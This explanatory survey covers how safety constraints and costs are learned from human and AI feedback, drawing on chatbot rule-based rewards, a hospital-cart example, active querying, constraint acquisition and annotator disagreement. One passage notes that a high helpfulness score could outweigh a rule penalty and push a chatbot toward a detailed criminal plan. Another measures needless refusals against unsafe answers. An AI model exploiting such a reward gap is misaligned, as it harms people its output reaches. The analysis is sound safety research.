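Training searches for weights that score each answer at least 1 point above the next. This takes a few minutes on a laptop because each type of response has only about 20 weights. The researchers generated the example answers with a language model and labelled 518 answers by hand to improve the grader's prompts. The choice of grader mattered, since the largest model judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

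Mu and colleagues compared the result with a chatbot trained on people's safety ratings. Researchers evaluated the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With people's safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper combines the two columns into a single score, which is 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the model trained on people's ratings. That score treats a needless refusal as equally bad as a harmful answer, so a developer who cares more about harm could prefer the people's ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the model trained on those ratings gave unsafe content 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the model trained with rules, according to the graders' propositions.

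In one experiment, when annotators rated answers to people at risk of self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use in other countries, because nobody had told them not to. To correct this, the researchers would have to relabel the answers or collect new ones, whereas with rules they can add a proposition and refit the weights.

Rule-based rewards have no cost limit and no Lagrange multiplier, so a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule, as with the engineer's fixed penalty for the cart. If the helpfulness model gave an unusually detailed criminal plan a score of 5, the plan's total would be 2, higher than the polite refusal's, and training would push the chatbot toward the plan. Mu and colleagues check the ranking on examples they didn't use for fitting, but those can't include every answer the chatbot may produce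 during training.

Their paper is also informative about company practice. Mu and colleagues assume a production setting in which developers fine-tune a chatbot again whenever its behaviour specification changes, and add rules to the usual reward model. They used simplified example policies in their experiments, however, and leave open how the people responsible should agree on the real ones.

### What does "disturb" mean?

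In the hospital example, the ward manager's rule is "do not disturb patients". Tabbara and colleagues had to define "disturb" for objects on a table. They included any contact, movement, tilting, toppling or spilling, even when the robot causes it indirectly by pushing one object into another. This definition works well for a wine bottle, but it does not cover a patient woken by a motor in the corridor. The table shows four night trips judged under three possible definitions.

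| What the cart does | Disturb = wake | Disturb = touch or move | Disturb = enter a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes a patient from the corridor | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Nudges a bed, but the patient sleeps on | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Brings painkillers to a patient who is awake and asked for them | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Blocks the corridor that a resuscitation team needs | allowed | allowed | allowed |

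A nurse would object to the first two trips and want the third, and none of the definitions matches the nurse's judgment on all three. The manager could combine the first two definitions, which would handle these trips but not one where the cart has to wake a patient who needs medicine at 3 a.m. A capable language model might allow that exception without being told to, from its general knowledge of hospitals. But then the outcome depends on how the model interprets "disturbance", and the manager can no longer find out what the rule forbids by reading it.

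Labels are a good way to settle such cases. The nurse could judge a few dozen borderline trips, and the engineer could revise the definition until the grader agrees with the nurse. Mu and colleagues did this with their 518 answers. Refining a rule this way takes far fewer labels than training a cost model from scratch, because the rule already covers the obvious cases.

The manager also has to choose a limit. Read literally, "do not" means a limit of zero, so if every trip carries a small risk of waking somebody, the cart can never leave its bay. The cart can follow a rule such as "Wake at most one patient a month."

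Defining "disturb" wouldn't help with the last row, because a blocked corridor doesn't disturb anyone in the ordinary sense. The manager wasn't thinking about a dozen carts when writing the rule. If the problem showed up in a simulator, the manager could add "always leave room for the emergency team", which would apply to every corridor in the hospital, including those the carts haven't yet blocked.

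## Which questions should a learner put to people, and how many does it need?

A nurse could settle what "disturb" means by judging a few dozen borderline trips, but someone has to find those trips first. If the engineer picks trips at random from the cart's log, most will be routine deliveries that nobody would object to, and the nurse's judgments will add almost no information.

Suppose the hospital wants to know how fast the cart may pass an occupied bed, and the cart has 15 speed settings. If one setting is too fast, so is every higher one. The highest acceptable setting could be any of the 15, or none could be acceptable, so there are 16 possibilities. Asking a nurse whether setting 8 is acceptable leaves eight possibilities, whatever the answer, and three more questions that each halve the possibilities leave one. A learner that picks settings at random needs about 22 questions on average,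 because it has to ask about both the highest acceptable setting and the one just above it.

Now suppose there are 15 places that may or may not be off limits, and knowing whether one is banned doesn't help predict the others. There are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible sets of bans. Each yes-or-no answer can only be counted on to halve the number of sets remaining, so the learner needs 15 questions. The speed settings took four questions because they have an order.

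The learner can need fewer questions on average if bans are rare. If each of the 15 places has a 5% chance of being off limits and the nurse watches one run that goes through all of them, there is a 46% chance that she finds nothing wrong, which clears every place with one answer. If she objects, the learner can split the run and ask about each half.

### Uncertainty and information

Ideally, a learner would ask the questions whose answers are expected to improve its final policy most. Chirra and colleagues point out that choosing a set of runs this way is computationally intractable, so practical methods use a substitute.

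The most common substitute is uncertainty sampling, which picks the runs whose labels the model is least sure of. If the model gives a run a probability $p$ of being safe, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and 0 when the model is certain. But a model can be unsure because it hasn't learned what people care about or because it has learned that people find the two options equally good, and a question helps only in the first case.

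Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, therefore chooses comparisons by the information that the answer is expected to provide. His thesis is about learning rewards, but the same calculation works for costs. With $K$ equally plausible models, where model $k$ predicts a given answer with probability $p_k$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the expected information is

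$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Suppose that in one model of the night nurse, she minds noise, and in another, she minds how close the cart comes to the beds. The table shows each model's probability that she prefers the first run in each pair.

| Pair of runs | Minds noise | Minds closeness | Uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical runs | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
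| Quiet and close, or loud and distant | 95% | 5% | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| Quiet and distant, or loud and close | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling doesn't distinguish between the two pairs, although only the second is worth asking about. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, which is why Bıyık considers the choice of comparisons so important.

In practice, the plausible models are usually several neural networks trained separately on the same answers, and the learner asks people about cases where the networks' predictions differ. Training several networks takes a lot of computation. The networks can also all make the same mistake, and the learner then doesn't ask about that case because their predictions match.

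### Asking about what is new

RLSF needs only one network, because it selects runs for people to label by how many unfamiliar states they contain. It counts how often each state has appeared in the runs that people have already labelled. It shows a person a new run if at least $e$ of the run's states have a count of zero, where $e$ is chosen by the engineers.

Exact sensor readings almost never repeat, so RLSF first groups similar states. It takes the dot product of a state's readings with each of $n$ random vectors and keeps only the signs, which gives the state a code of $n$ pluses and minuses. If the reading vectors of two states are $\theta$ degrees apart, the states agree on each sign with probability $1-\theta/180$. With 10 signs, states 2 degrees apart share a code 89% of the time, and states 20 degrees apart share one 31% of the time. A longer code makes the groups smaller, so more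 runs count as new.

Novelty sampling needs no schedule for its questions, because nearly every run is new at first and fewer are as the policy settles down. Chirra and colleagues compared it with methods that asked a fixed total of 2,000 queries and chose runs either at random or by entropy. These methods either spread the queries evenly over training or asked most of them early. Choosing by entropy worked better than random choice, and asking most queries early worked better than spreading them out. Novelty sampling beat all of these combinations with about 1,950 queries.

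Chirra and colleagues also found that the cost model was less accurate on runs that counted as new, which supports their explanation of why the method works. However, the comparison averaged only three training runs and didn't include disagreement between several networks. It shows that novelty is a good method that takes little computation, but not that it is the best one.

Novelty sampling can also stop asking for feedback too early. The learner needed more safe runs through the harmless doorway to the pharmacy to correct the doorway's high cost, but by then every state on the way is familiar, so RLSF wouldn't show those runs to anyone. With a camera, it would ask for too much feedback, because each visitor's coat would make the state look new and the nurse would have to judge the run.

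### Constraints that don't affect the choice

An answer can be informative without changing what the cart does. Suppose the cart has one approved route, which takes 10 minutes, and the engineer is considering three others. A basement corridor takes 8 minutes and has a 50% chance of being acceptable. A route through the lobby takes 11 minutes and also has a 50% chance. The route past the ward takes 6 minutes but has only a 5% chance.

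Asking about the basement saves an expected 1 minute per trip, and asking about the ward saves 0.2 minutes. Asking about the lobby saves nothing, because the cart wouldn't go that way even with permission. Ranking the questions by entropy would put the lobby equal to the basement and well above the ward.

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, work out how many measurements this kind of reasoning can save. They study linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly tries one of several options and there are no states to track. Each trial gives noisy readings of the option's reward and of its safety value, which has to stay under a known limit. Both are weighted sums of the option's features, with unknown weights. The learner has to find, with high probability, an option close to the best safe one.

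For options that share no features, the number of trials needed to settle whether option $z$ is safe is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\big(g(z) + v(z) + w(z) + \epsilon\big)^2}$$

Here $g$ is the option's distance from the safety limit, on either side, and $v$ is the amount by which the option exceeds the limit, or 0 if it is safe. The third term, $w$, is how much less reward the option gives than the best clearly safe option, and $\epsilon$ is the error the engineers will tolerate. If any of these is large, a few trials are enough.

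Camilleri and colleagues illustrate this with three options. The first is safe and gives the most reward. The second gives nearly as much but is very unsafe, so the learner rules it out on safety and never has to measure the small difference in reward. The third is barely unsafe but gives much less reward, so the learner rules it out on reward.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is negligible, and the third option exceeds the limit by 0.01 and gives 0.5 less reward than the first. Proving it unsafe would take $1/0.02^2$, or 2,500, units of measurement. Because its reward is so low, the formula requires only about 4, plus about as many to establish that the reward is lower.

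The learner can take this shortcut only after it has found a better option that is safe. The algorithm by Camilleri and colleagues therefore alternates between improving its estimates of safety and reward, halving its tolerance each round.

Shared features reduce the number of trials further. If a route's cost is a weighted sum of three features, accurate cost readings from three suitably different routes determine the cost of every other route. If the engineers also know the reward, as RLSF assumes, the learner can start with the fastest route and try progressively slower ones until it finds an acceptable one.

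These results don't carry over directly to a nurse's judgements, because the learner in them receives numerical readings, whereas a nurse gives yes-or-no answers. The information gathered this way also applies to only one decision. If the hospital closes the basement corridor and the 10-minute route, the lobby becomes relevant, and the learner has no information about it.

### Questions about side effects

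The same reasoning limits how many side effects a learner has to ask about. A cart might push a laundry trolley aside, prop open a fire door or leave tracks on a wet floor, and an engineer could list 40 such effects. Suppose the 10-minute route has none of them, and only two plans are faster. One takes 6 minutes but moves the trolley and props open the door. The other takes 7 minutes and crosses the wet floor. The cart can avoid the other 37 effects without losing time, so the learner doesn't need to ask about them for this errand.

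The learner should probably ask about the fire door first. If the answer is no, the 6-minute plan is ruled out, so the learner can skip the trolley and ask only about the floor. If the door and the trolley are both fine, the cart can take the 6-minute route and the learner doesn't need to ask about the floor. Two or three questions are always enough.

This works only for effects on the list. If the engineer forgot to list the noise from the cart's motor, neither the plans nor the questions will reflect it.

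### Learning a complete set of rules

Sometimes people need all the rules because they have to solve a new version of the problem every week, as with staff rosters. In constraint programming, a user writes down the rules and a solver finds a roster that satisfies them. A program can instead learn the rules by asking the user to classify possible solutions, which is called constraint acquisition.

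Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, use a nurse roster with 105 slots over a week and 18 nurses as one of their tests. No nurse may work twice in a day, or work the last shift of one day and the first shift of the next. That comes to 885 rules about pairs of slots. The program starts with 32,760 candidate rules, six possible relations (such as "equal" or "not equal") for every pair.

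The program then repeats these steps:

1. It fills in all or part of a roster so that it obeys every rule learned so far but breaks at least one candidate, and asks whether the roster is acceptable.
2. If the answer is yes, it deletes every candidate that the roster breaks.
3. If the answer is no, it removes some of the slots and asks again, until it has found which slots cause the problem.
4. It tries other nurses in those slots to find out which relation the rule requires.

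The third step takes few questions because it removes half the slots at a time, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the roster's size. But there are many rules to find. In *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) counted the questions needed for a Sudoku with irregular boxes, which has 811 rules and 19,440 candidate rules. An existing algorithm needed between 5,042 and 7,153 questions, depending on how it generated them, which is far fewer than one per candidate but still too many to ask a nurse.

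They reduced the number of questions in two ways. Their program starts with a few variables and adds the others one at a time, which keeps the questions short. It also estimates how likely each candidate is to be a real rule. A good question shows an example that breaks many candidates that are probably false, so that a "yes, this is acceptable" eliminates them all. Candidates that are probably true are better tested separately, because a "no" then leaves few rules that the example could have broken.

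The threshold is the probability at which two ways of finding a rule take about the same number of questions. If each candidate has probability $P$ of being real, testing candidates one by one takes about $1/P$ questions, while searching through a rejected solution with $n$ variables takes about $\log n$. With 81 variables and base-2 logarithms, the program should test a candidate separately if $P$ is at least 16%. Together, these changes cut the number of questions by up to 60%.

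The first version estimated $P$ by counting how often each relation had turned out to be a real rule. *Learning to Learn* replaces the count with a classifier that also considers which variables a candidate connects, such as two cells in the same row. On problems whose rules have a pattern, the program needed 52% fewer questions on average when the best classifier guided the main questions than it did without guidance. Guiding the follow-up questions as well saved another 10%. The classifier gave no real advantage on a problem with randomly generated rules. Like the 15 unrelated bans, those rules have no structure that would let one answer help predict another.

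A program can also start with a few accepted solutions and use questions to correct its guesses. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a four-by-four Sudoku. If the program sees two solved grids and both happen to have four different numbers on the diagonal, it may conclude that this is a rule. It then asks whether a grid that breaks only this supposed rule is acceptable. A "yes" is evidence against the rule, while a "no" makes the program more confident that the rule is real.

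The same kind of question could test the bans that a cart infers from demonstrations.

### Behaviour that never happens

The rosters that the program makes up are hypothetical, and nobody works them. A question about the cart can also be hypothetical if the engineer has a simulator that can produce a convincing video of a run. The simulator can send the cart through a doorway that the current policy avoids. RLSF can't correct the cost of that doorway, because it collects feedback only on runs that its current policy has made.

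Hypothetical questions also let the learner ask about dangerous behaviour without trying it. In a bandit problem like the one Camilleri and colleagues study, the learner discovers very unsafe options by trying them. That is acceptable when choosing a route in a simulator, but not when the result could be a real collision with a bed.

If the learner isn't limited to runs from the current policy, it can search for the most useful ones to ask about. It could choose a run on which several cost models disagree, or one with a high reward and a low estimated cost. Training will steer the policy towards runs of the second kind whether or not the cost estimate is right, so if the nurse objects to one, the engineer has found a mistake before the policy could exploit it. Red-teaming serves a similar purpose for language models.

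A silent simulation would mislead the nurse just as a silent recording would. A search for extreme runs adds to the problem, because it tends to find situations the simulator gets wrong. Some of those could never occur, so showing them to her would waste her time.

### Requesting a demonstration

A learner can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. This would help it learn rules that rarely affect an errand, but it first has to work out which errand would reveal them.

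In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) choose where a demonstration starts and ends. They represent the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible functions instead of a single estimate. The range is narrow near places where earlier demonstrations reached the constraint's boundary and wide elsewhere.

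The method samples several plausible constraints from this model. On the boundary of each one, it finds the point where the model is least certain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them would run into the boundary near that point. If the obstacle bulges outwards, the start and goal go on either side of it, so the demonstrator has to go around. The method also tries a second pair, placed along a line that crosses the boundary, because boundaries can curve inwards.

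In the hospital, the learner might ask a porter to take something from the linen room to the laundry, because the ward lies between the two rooms. The porter's route would show how much space to leave around the ward. Unlike safety labelling, this never requires anyone to produce an example of unsafe behaviour.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with choosing starts and goals at random. The first three rows of the table are for a simulated vehicle, and the last is for a simulated drone. The figures are the share of test points each method wrongly classified as safe or unsafe.

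| Constraint | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first shape | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Vehicle, second shape | 0% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle, third shape | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Drone, hourglass shape | 0.81% | 5.77% |

With the vehicle, most of the improvement was near the boundaries, because random demonstrations were already enough to identify the inside of each obstacle.

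A solver computed these demonstrations, and each was at least locally the shortest path that respected the constraint. The method relies on this because it treats a bend in the path as evidence of a boundary. A porter who leaves a wider gap than the constraint requires, or stops to chat, would mislead it. It is also unclear how many errands a porter would agree to run solely to provide demonstrations for a cart.

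### Questions the learner can't think of

All these methods choose among questions that the learner can already express. Tsouros and colleagues assume in both papers that some combination of the candidates matches the user's real rules. Under that assumption, the user would have to accept any roster that breaks no candidate, so their program never asks about one. If the hospital requires an experienced nurse on every shift and no candidate mentions experience, the program can finish without asking about it.

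The other methods have the same limitation. If the cart has no microphone, RLSF can't distinguish a loud run through a familiar corridor from a quiet one, so it doesn't count the loud run as new. Noise also can't make the predictions of several cost models differ if they all use those same inputs.

If the nurse approves a run on Monday and rejects a seemingly identical one on Tuesday, she may have made a mistake, or the runs may have differed in a way the cart didn't record. Asking her again won't reveal the difference. Uncertainty sampling might keep choosing questions about that corridor for weeks, whereas novelty sampling would never choose another.

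Asking the nurse to explain her answer might help more. Balafas and colleagues describe an earlier system that learns forbidden combinations directly, without a list of candidate rules. A language model uses the user's explanation to identify which constraint a proposed solution broke. The system still has to connect the explanation to something it can represent, so it can use "it was too loud" only if it has a way to measure sound.

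The case of a dozen carts blocking a corridor is even harder. If each cart records only its own position, a run down that corridor looks familiar no matter how many other carts are there, so the learner has no reason to show it to the nurse. Language models can now conduct open-ended interviews, which might reveal that the emergency team needs space, but only if someone in the conversation thinks of it.

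## How far can the people who give the feedback be relied on?

Suppose three nurses watch a recording in which the cart wakes a patient, and all of them mark the run safe. The first pressed the wrong key. The second saw the patient wake but thinks a brief disturbance is acceptable. The third had no sound and didn't notice the patient wake. The cost model gets the same label from all three, but each case needs a different remedy. The first nurse would correct the slip on a second look, the hospital has to decide whose standard applies in the second case, and the third nurse needs a recording with sound.

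Collecting more labels and taking a majority vote reduces errors from slips, but it can make a harm more likely to be missed. If each nurse presses the wrong key on 10% of runs, a majority vote of three nurses gives the wrong label on only 2.8%. But if 60% of nurses would miss a certain harm, a vote of three misses it 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 misses it 98%.

### Careless errors

Random errors make the learned cost of dangerous behaviour too low. If people press the wrong key on a share $e$ of runs, even the worst run gets a "safe" label that often. However many labels people give, the Bradley-Terry model then has no reason to give any run a cost above

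$$C_{\max} = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

Suppose four of a policy's five runs have a true cost of −2 and the other has a cost of 10. The average is 0.4, which is over a limit of 0. If 10% of the feedback is wrong, the learned costs are about −1.4 and 2.2, so the average is −0.7 and the policy appears to be within the limit. PbCRL's noise test showed that errors in comparisons also distort the learned costs.

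The usual remedy for unreliable feedback is to find careless raters and discard their work. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They then removed 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combines these ratings with ratings of another 990 conversations and excludes 31 raters. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often, but an honest rater with unusual standards would also do this. The researchers therefore checked each suspicious rater's answers by hand before removing anyone.

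### Disagreement about what is safe

The 104 raters who remained in DICES still disagreed a lot. Each judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater found at least one problem, such as bias or misinformation. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

A cost model reduces such a split to one number. If 70% of people call an answer safe, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a cost of −0.85. This is below a limit of 0, so a model could give this answer every time, although 30% of people object to it. With a limit of −2.2, it could do so only if at least 90% called the answer safe. The limit therefore also determines what share of people the developer is willing to overrule. The cost doesn't show whether everyone is slightly unsure or a minority is certain that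 the answer is harmful.

Taking a majority vote before training hides disagreement among the people giving feedback, because an answer that 30% of them object to is labelled "safe". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that this makes reward models and safety classifiers overconfident about the cases that people dispute. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments covered only the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in one dataset.

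Balancing the rater pool by race and gender may not be enough to represent the range of opinion. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* found no clear difference by gender alone, or between the main racial groups, when other traits were held constant. The exception was a mixed category of only seven raters, whose odds of not answering "safe" were 2.6 times those of White raters. Combinations of traits mattered more. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety problems than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more.

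*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the US to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline. The content of the request explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones.

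They also tested personalisation as a remedy. GPT-4.1 was given ratings of 100 requests and predicted ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points on a 100-point scale when it was given a person's own ratings, and by 25.4 when it was given the group's average ratings. A chatbot could use such predictions to apply a different standard to each user, but a hospital cart can't, because everyone on the ward hears the same motor.

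The right remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) points out that annotators may have misunderstood the task, read an ambiguous policy differently or hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings, and clearer wording helps with ambiguity. If people hold different values, somebody has to decide how to accommodate them. Clarifying a policy can also require a choice between values, so the last two causes can't always be separated.

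Oesterling and colleagues train a simple model of each annotator on that person's existing labels. The model learns which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, lead the annotator to call a text unsafe. An analyst can then compare annotators' standards without asking for their reasons, which people often report inaccurately. The models predicted more than 80% of AI annotators' labels correctly. Applied to the human ratings in DICES, they revealed misread instructions and systematic differences between demographic groups.

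Sometimes people agree about which things are worse but not about where to draw the line. *DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harms to disabled people. Its four annotators ranked the categories of harmful prompts almost identically, but their median severity ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Their agreement was low when they labelled the models' answers harmful or safe, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

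People who agree on a ranking can contribute comparisons to the same cost function even if they disagree about the limit. Their safety labels are harder to combine, because the labels set the function's zero point. But the evidence for a shared ranking comes from four people and broad categories, so those four may have ranked individual prompts differently.

Discarding disputed answers can also skew the measured harm rate. In *DisaBench*, the annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 answers, and a fifth rater judged 57 of those harmful. Including the disputed answers raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%.

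### Harm that annotators can't see

If no annotator notices a harm, they all label the behaviour safe, and the cost model learns with high confidence that it is. Modelling each annotator separately won't reveal the problem, because those models learn only from what the annotators noticed.

The DICES ratings suggest how much ordinary raters might miss. A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation, and other experts checked the labels. The expert labels differed from the majority view of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%.

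Careless errors would probably not be so one-sided, especially in a majority of 104 people. But the experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may be applying a stricter policy as well as noticing more. The 30% therefore includes differences of opinion. It also comes from conversations that people had deliberately steered towards problematic content.

Another remedy is to ask the people the content is about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares their ratings of potentially toxic content with outsiders' ratings. Outsiders more often missed harm in content about Asian people. For content about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, they more often saw harm where members of the group saw none. Always using the stricter rating would therefore overcorrect in some cases. In *DisaBench*, too, each annotator gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability.

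These comparisons show that experts and affected people give different labels, but not that a language model trained on those labels causes less harm.

### AI systems as annotators

AI annotators are cheaper than people and don't get tired, and in some tests they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 answers, two per answer. Kappa was 0.71 between the AI judge and the people, and 0.76 between the people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 80 examples, AI judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers from a test of South Asian languages, and found a kappa of 0.64.

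AI judges do worse on subtler harms. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested an AI judge on 100 mental-health counselling dialogues. The judge agreed with one annotator 86.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33. Most of the dialogues were harmful, so random labelling with the same shares of harmful labels would produce about 80% agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance. Different judges also gave conflicting verdicts on the same answer.

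Using one AI judge for every label would apply the same standard everywhere, which would make the labels more uniform but wouldn't settle disagreements between people. If the judge consistently misses a type of harm, its errors won't cancel out as random ones do. Comparing the judge's labels with people's won't reveal this problem if the people miss the same harm, because the judge could agree with them perfectly and still be wrong.

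### Control-task trials with real people

Language-model developers have collected hundreds of thousands of human judgements, though pairs of annotators often disagree, as they did in Safe RLHF. Researchers working on control tasks have far less data. Four of the control-task experiments described above used human subjects, about 40 people in all. Scobee and Sastry used walks by 16 people, and Xie and colleagues used corrections from 15. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people take over a robot arm, and Cai and colleagues had one person take over a simulated car.

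Only the first two learned an explicit constraint, and only Xie and colleagues learned it from people's reactions to a robot. Online workers also wrote rules for HazardWorld, but they didn't judge any behaviour. Scripts provided all the feedback for RLSF and PbCRL, the two methods that train a neural cost model on labels or comparisons of robot behaviour.

The trials suggest that real people, unlike scripts, sometimes correct a robot wrongly, and that they may take over because it has stalled, not because its current action is bad. But none of these results shows how often two people disagree about whether a robot's behaviour is safe, or what happens to a robot trained on both people's judgements.

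### People with different goals who fear the same things

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study people who want different things but agree about danger. For example, porters might prefer a fast cart and nurses a slow one, while both groups want it to stay out of the operating theatre. Each person compares runs by overall preference, without a separate question about safety. A person of type $z$ scores a run by adding up

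$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where $r_{\text{user}}$ reflects personal goals, and $r_{\text{share}}$ is $-K$ for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

Lin and Brown prove that everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one if

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a run. Suppose a run has 50 steps and personal rewards are between −1 and 1. The total personal reward is then between −50 and 50, so it can favour an unsafe run by at most 100. A penalty above 100 for a single unsafe step always outweighs that. For runs of 500 steps, the penalty would have to be above 1,000.

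When this condition holds, a single Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. This is because the model ranks runs by their Borda count, which is how often a run would beat a randomly chosen run, averaged over everyone's comparisons. If everybody prefers one run to another, the preferred run always has the higher count.

### How the largest group's goals take over

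The pooled model also learns personal goals. If porters and nurses provide equal amounts of data, their opposing goals may cancel out, but if one group provides most of the data, its goals dominate. In the table, a run's score for each group is the number of other runs the group considers worse. The last two columns average these scores.

| Run | Porters | Nurses | Equal shares of data | 80% from porters |
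|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and fast | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Safe and medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe and slow | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the groups give equal shares of the feedback, the model learns only that the unsafe run is worse, but if porters give 80% of it, the model ranks the runs exactly as they do. If the hospital then wants the cart to carry hot soup slowly, adding this learned reward to the new task's reward pushes the cart to go faster.

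Lin and Brown prove that a group's ranking takes over completely if its share of the data is above

$$\frac{|\mathcal{T}|-1}{N+|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of possible runs, and $N$ is the smallest number of runs that the group ranks between any two runs on which people disagree. The example has four runs and $N$ is 0, so a share above 75% guarantees a takeover. This threshold is higher than necessary, since any majority would be enough in the example.

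The weight on the learned reward is also hard to choose, as with any fixed penalty. If the weight is too large, the cart pursues the majority's old goals instead of the new task.

### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown avoid adding the two rewards. Their method first learns how to satisfy different kinds of people, then combines those behaviours to do the new task:

1. An encoder network reads 16 comparisons by one person and summarises that person's goals in four numbers. A reward model uses the summary to predict the person's choices.
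2. A low-level policy learns to act as a person with a given summary would want. Each summary therefore corresponds to a skill, such as driving fast while avoiding danger.
3. A high-level policy learns which skill to use at each step. It maximises the new task's reward, with a penalty for summaries unlike those in the original data.

The cart could then carry soup at a medium pace by alternating between the porters' fast skill and the nurses' slow one. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, so does any combination of them.

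This argument works only for rules about single steps. Suppose a run may have a total cost of at most 1, and one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step while another does so at the second. Each skill alone stays within the limit, but a policy that uses the first skill for one step and then switches to the other has a total cost of 2. Lin and Brown suggest keeping each skill for longer, which makes the policy less flexible.

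The experiments test two versions on six simulated tasks. Safe-VPL trains the skills on a learned reward, while Safe-CPL trains them directly on the comparisons. In the table, a reward of 1 matches that of an algorithm that knows the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 matches that of a policy trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety rule known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
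| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Sum of rewards, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills did better than the sum on average, but not on every task. In a task with two walls, the sum earned more reward with no violations. In a navigation task, Safe-VPL had a higher cost than the sum (0.17 against 0.10).

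The advantage was clearer when one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Averaged over a range of weights, the sum's reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Each version of the skill method lost at most 0.02 in reward, and its cost rose by at most about 0.02. The sum's averages include some poor weights, so a well-tuned sum would do better, but finding the right weight requires a way to measure safety.

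Comparisons about safety alone gave the best results of any method that wasn't given the true rule. Developers who can still ask people about safety separately, as Safe RLHF does, should probably do so. The skill method is more useful for existing data that mixes people's goals with their safety judgements.

Lin and Brown also ran a small language test, in which a policy chose between two answers about pets and some answers contained harmful remarks. A policy trained on the task reward alone earned 0.95 but chose a harmful answer 24% of the time. Lin and Brown's policy earned 0.75 and never chose one. That is about the highest reward possible without choosing harmful answers, because the task reward was higher for the harmful answer in roughly a quarter of the pairs.

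The control-task experiments didn't meet the theorem's condition. They used a penalty of 10 and compared segments of 16 or 64 steps. For those lengths, the theorem's lower bound on the penalty is 32 or 128 if personal rewards can reach 1 in size. A larger penalty made it harder for the agents to explore. The low costs in these experiments are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

The preferences were also all synthetic, generated as if everyone agreed on what is dangerous. When the researchers flipped some preferences at random, safety got worse but task reward hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only task performance wouldn't notice. Safety also got worse when the encoder was given fewer comparisons per person. With little evidence about someone's goals, the method can mistake the less dangerous of two unsafe runs for something that person wants.

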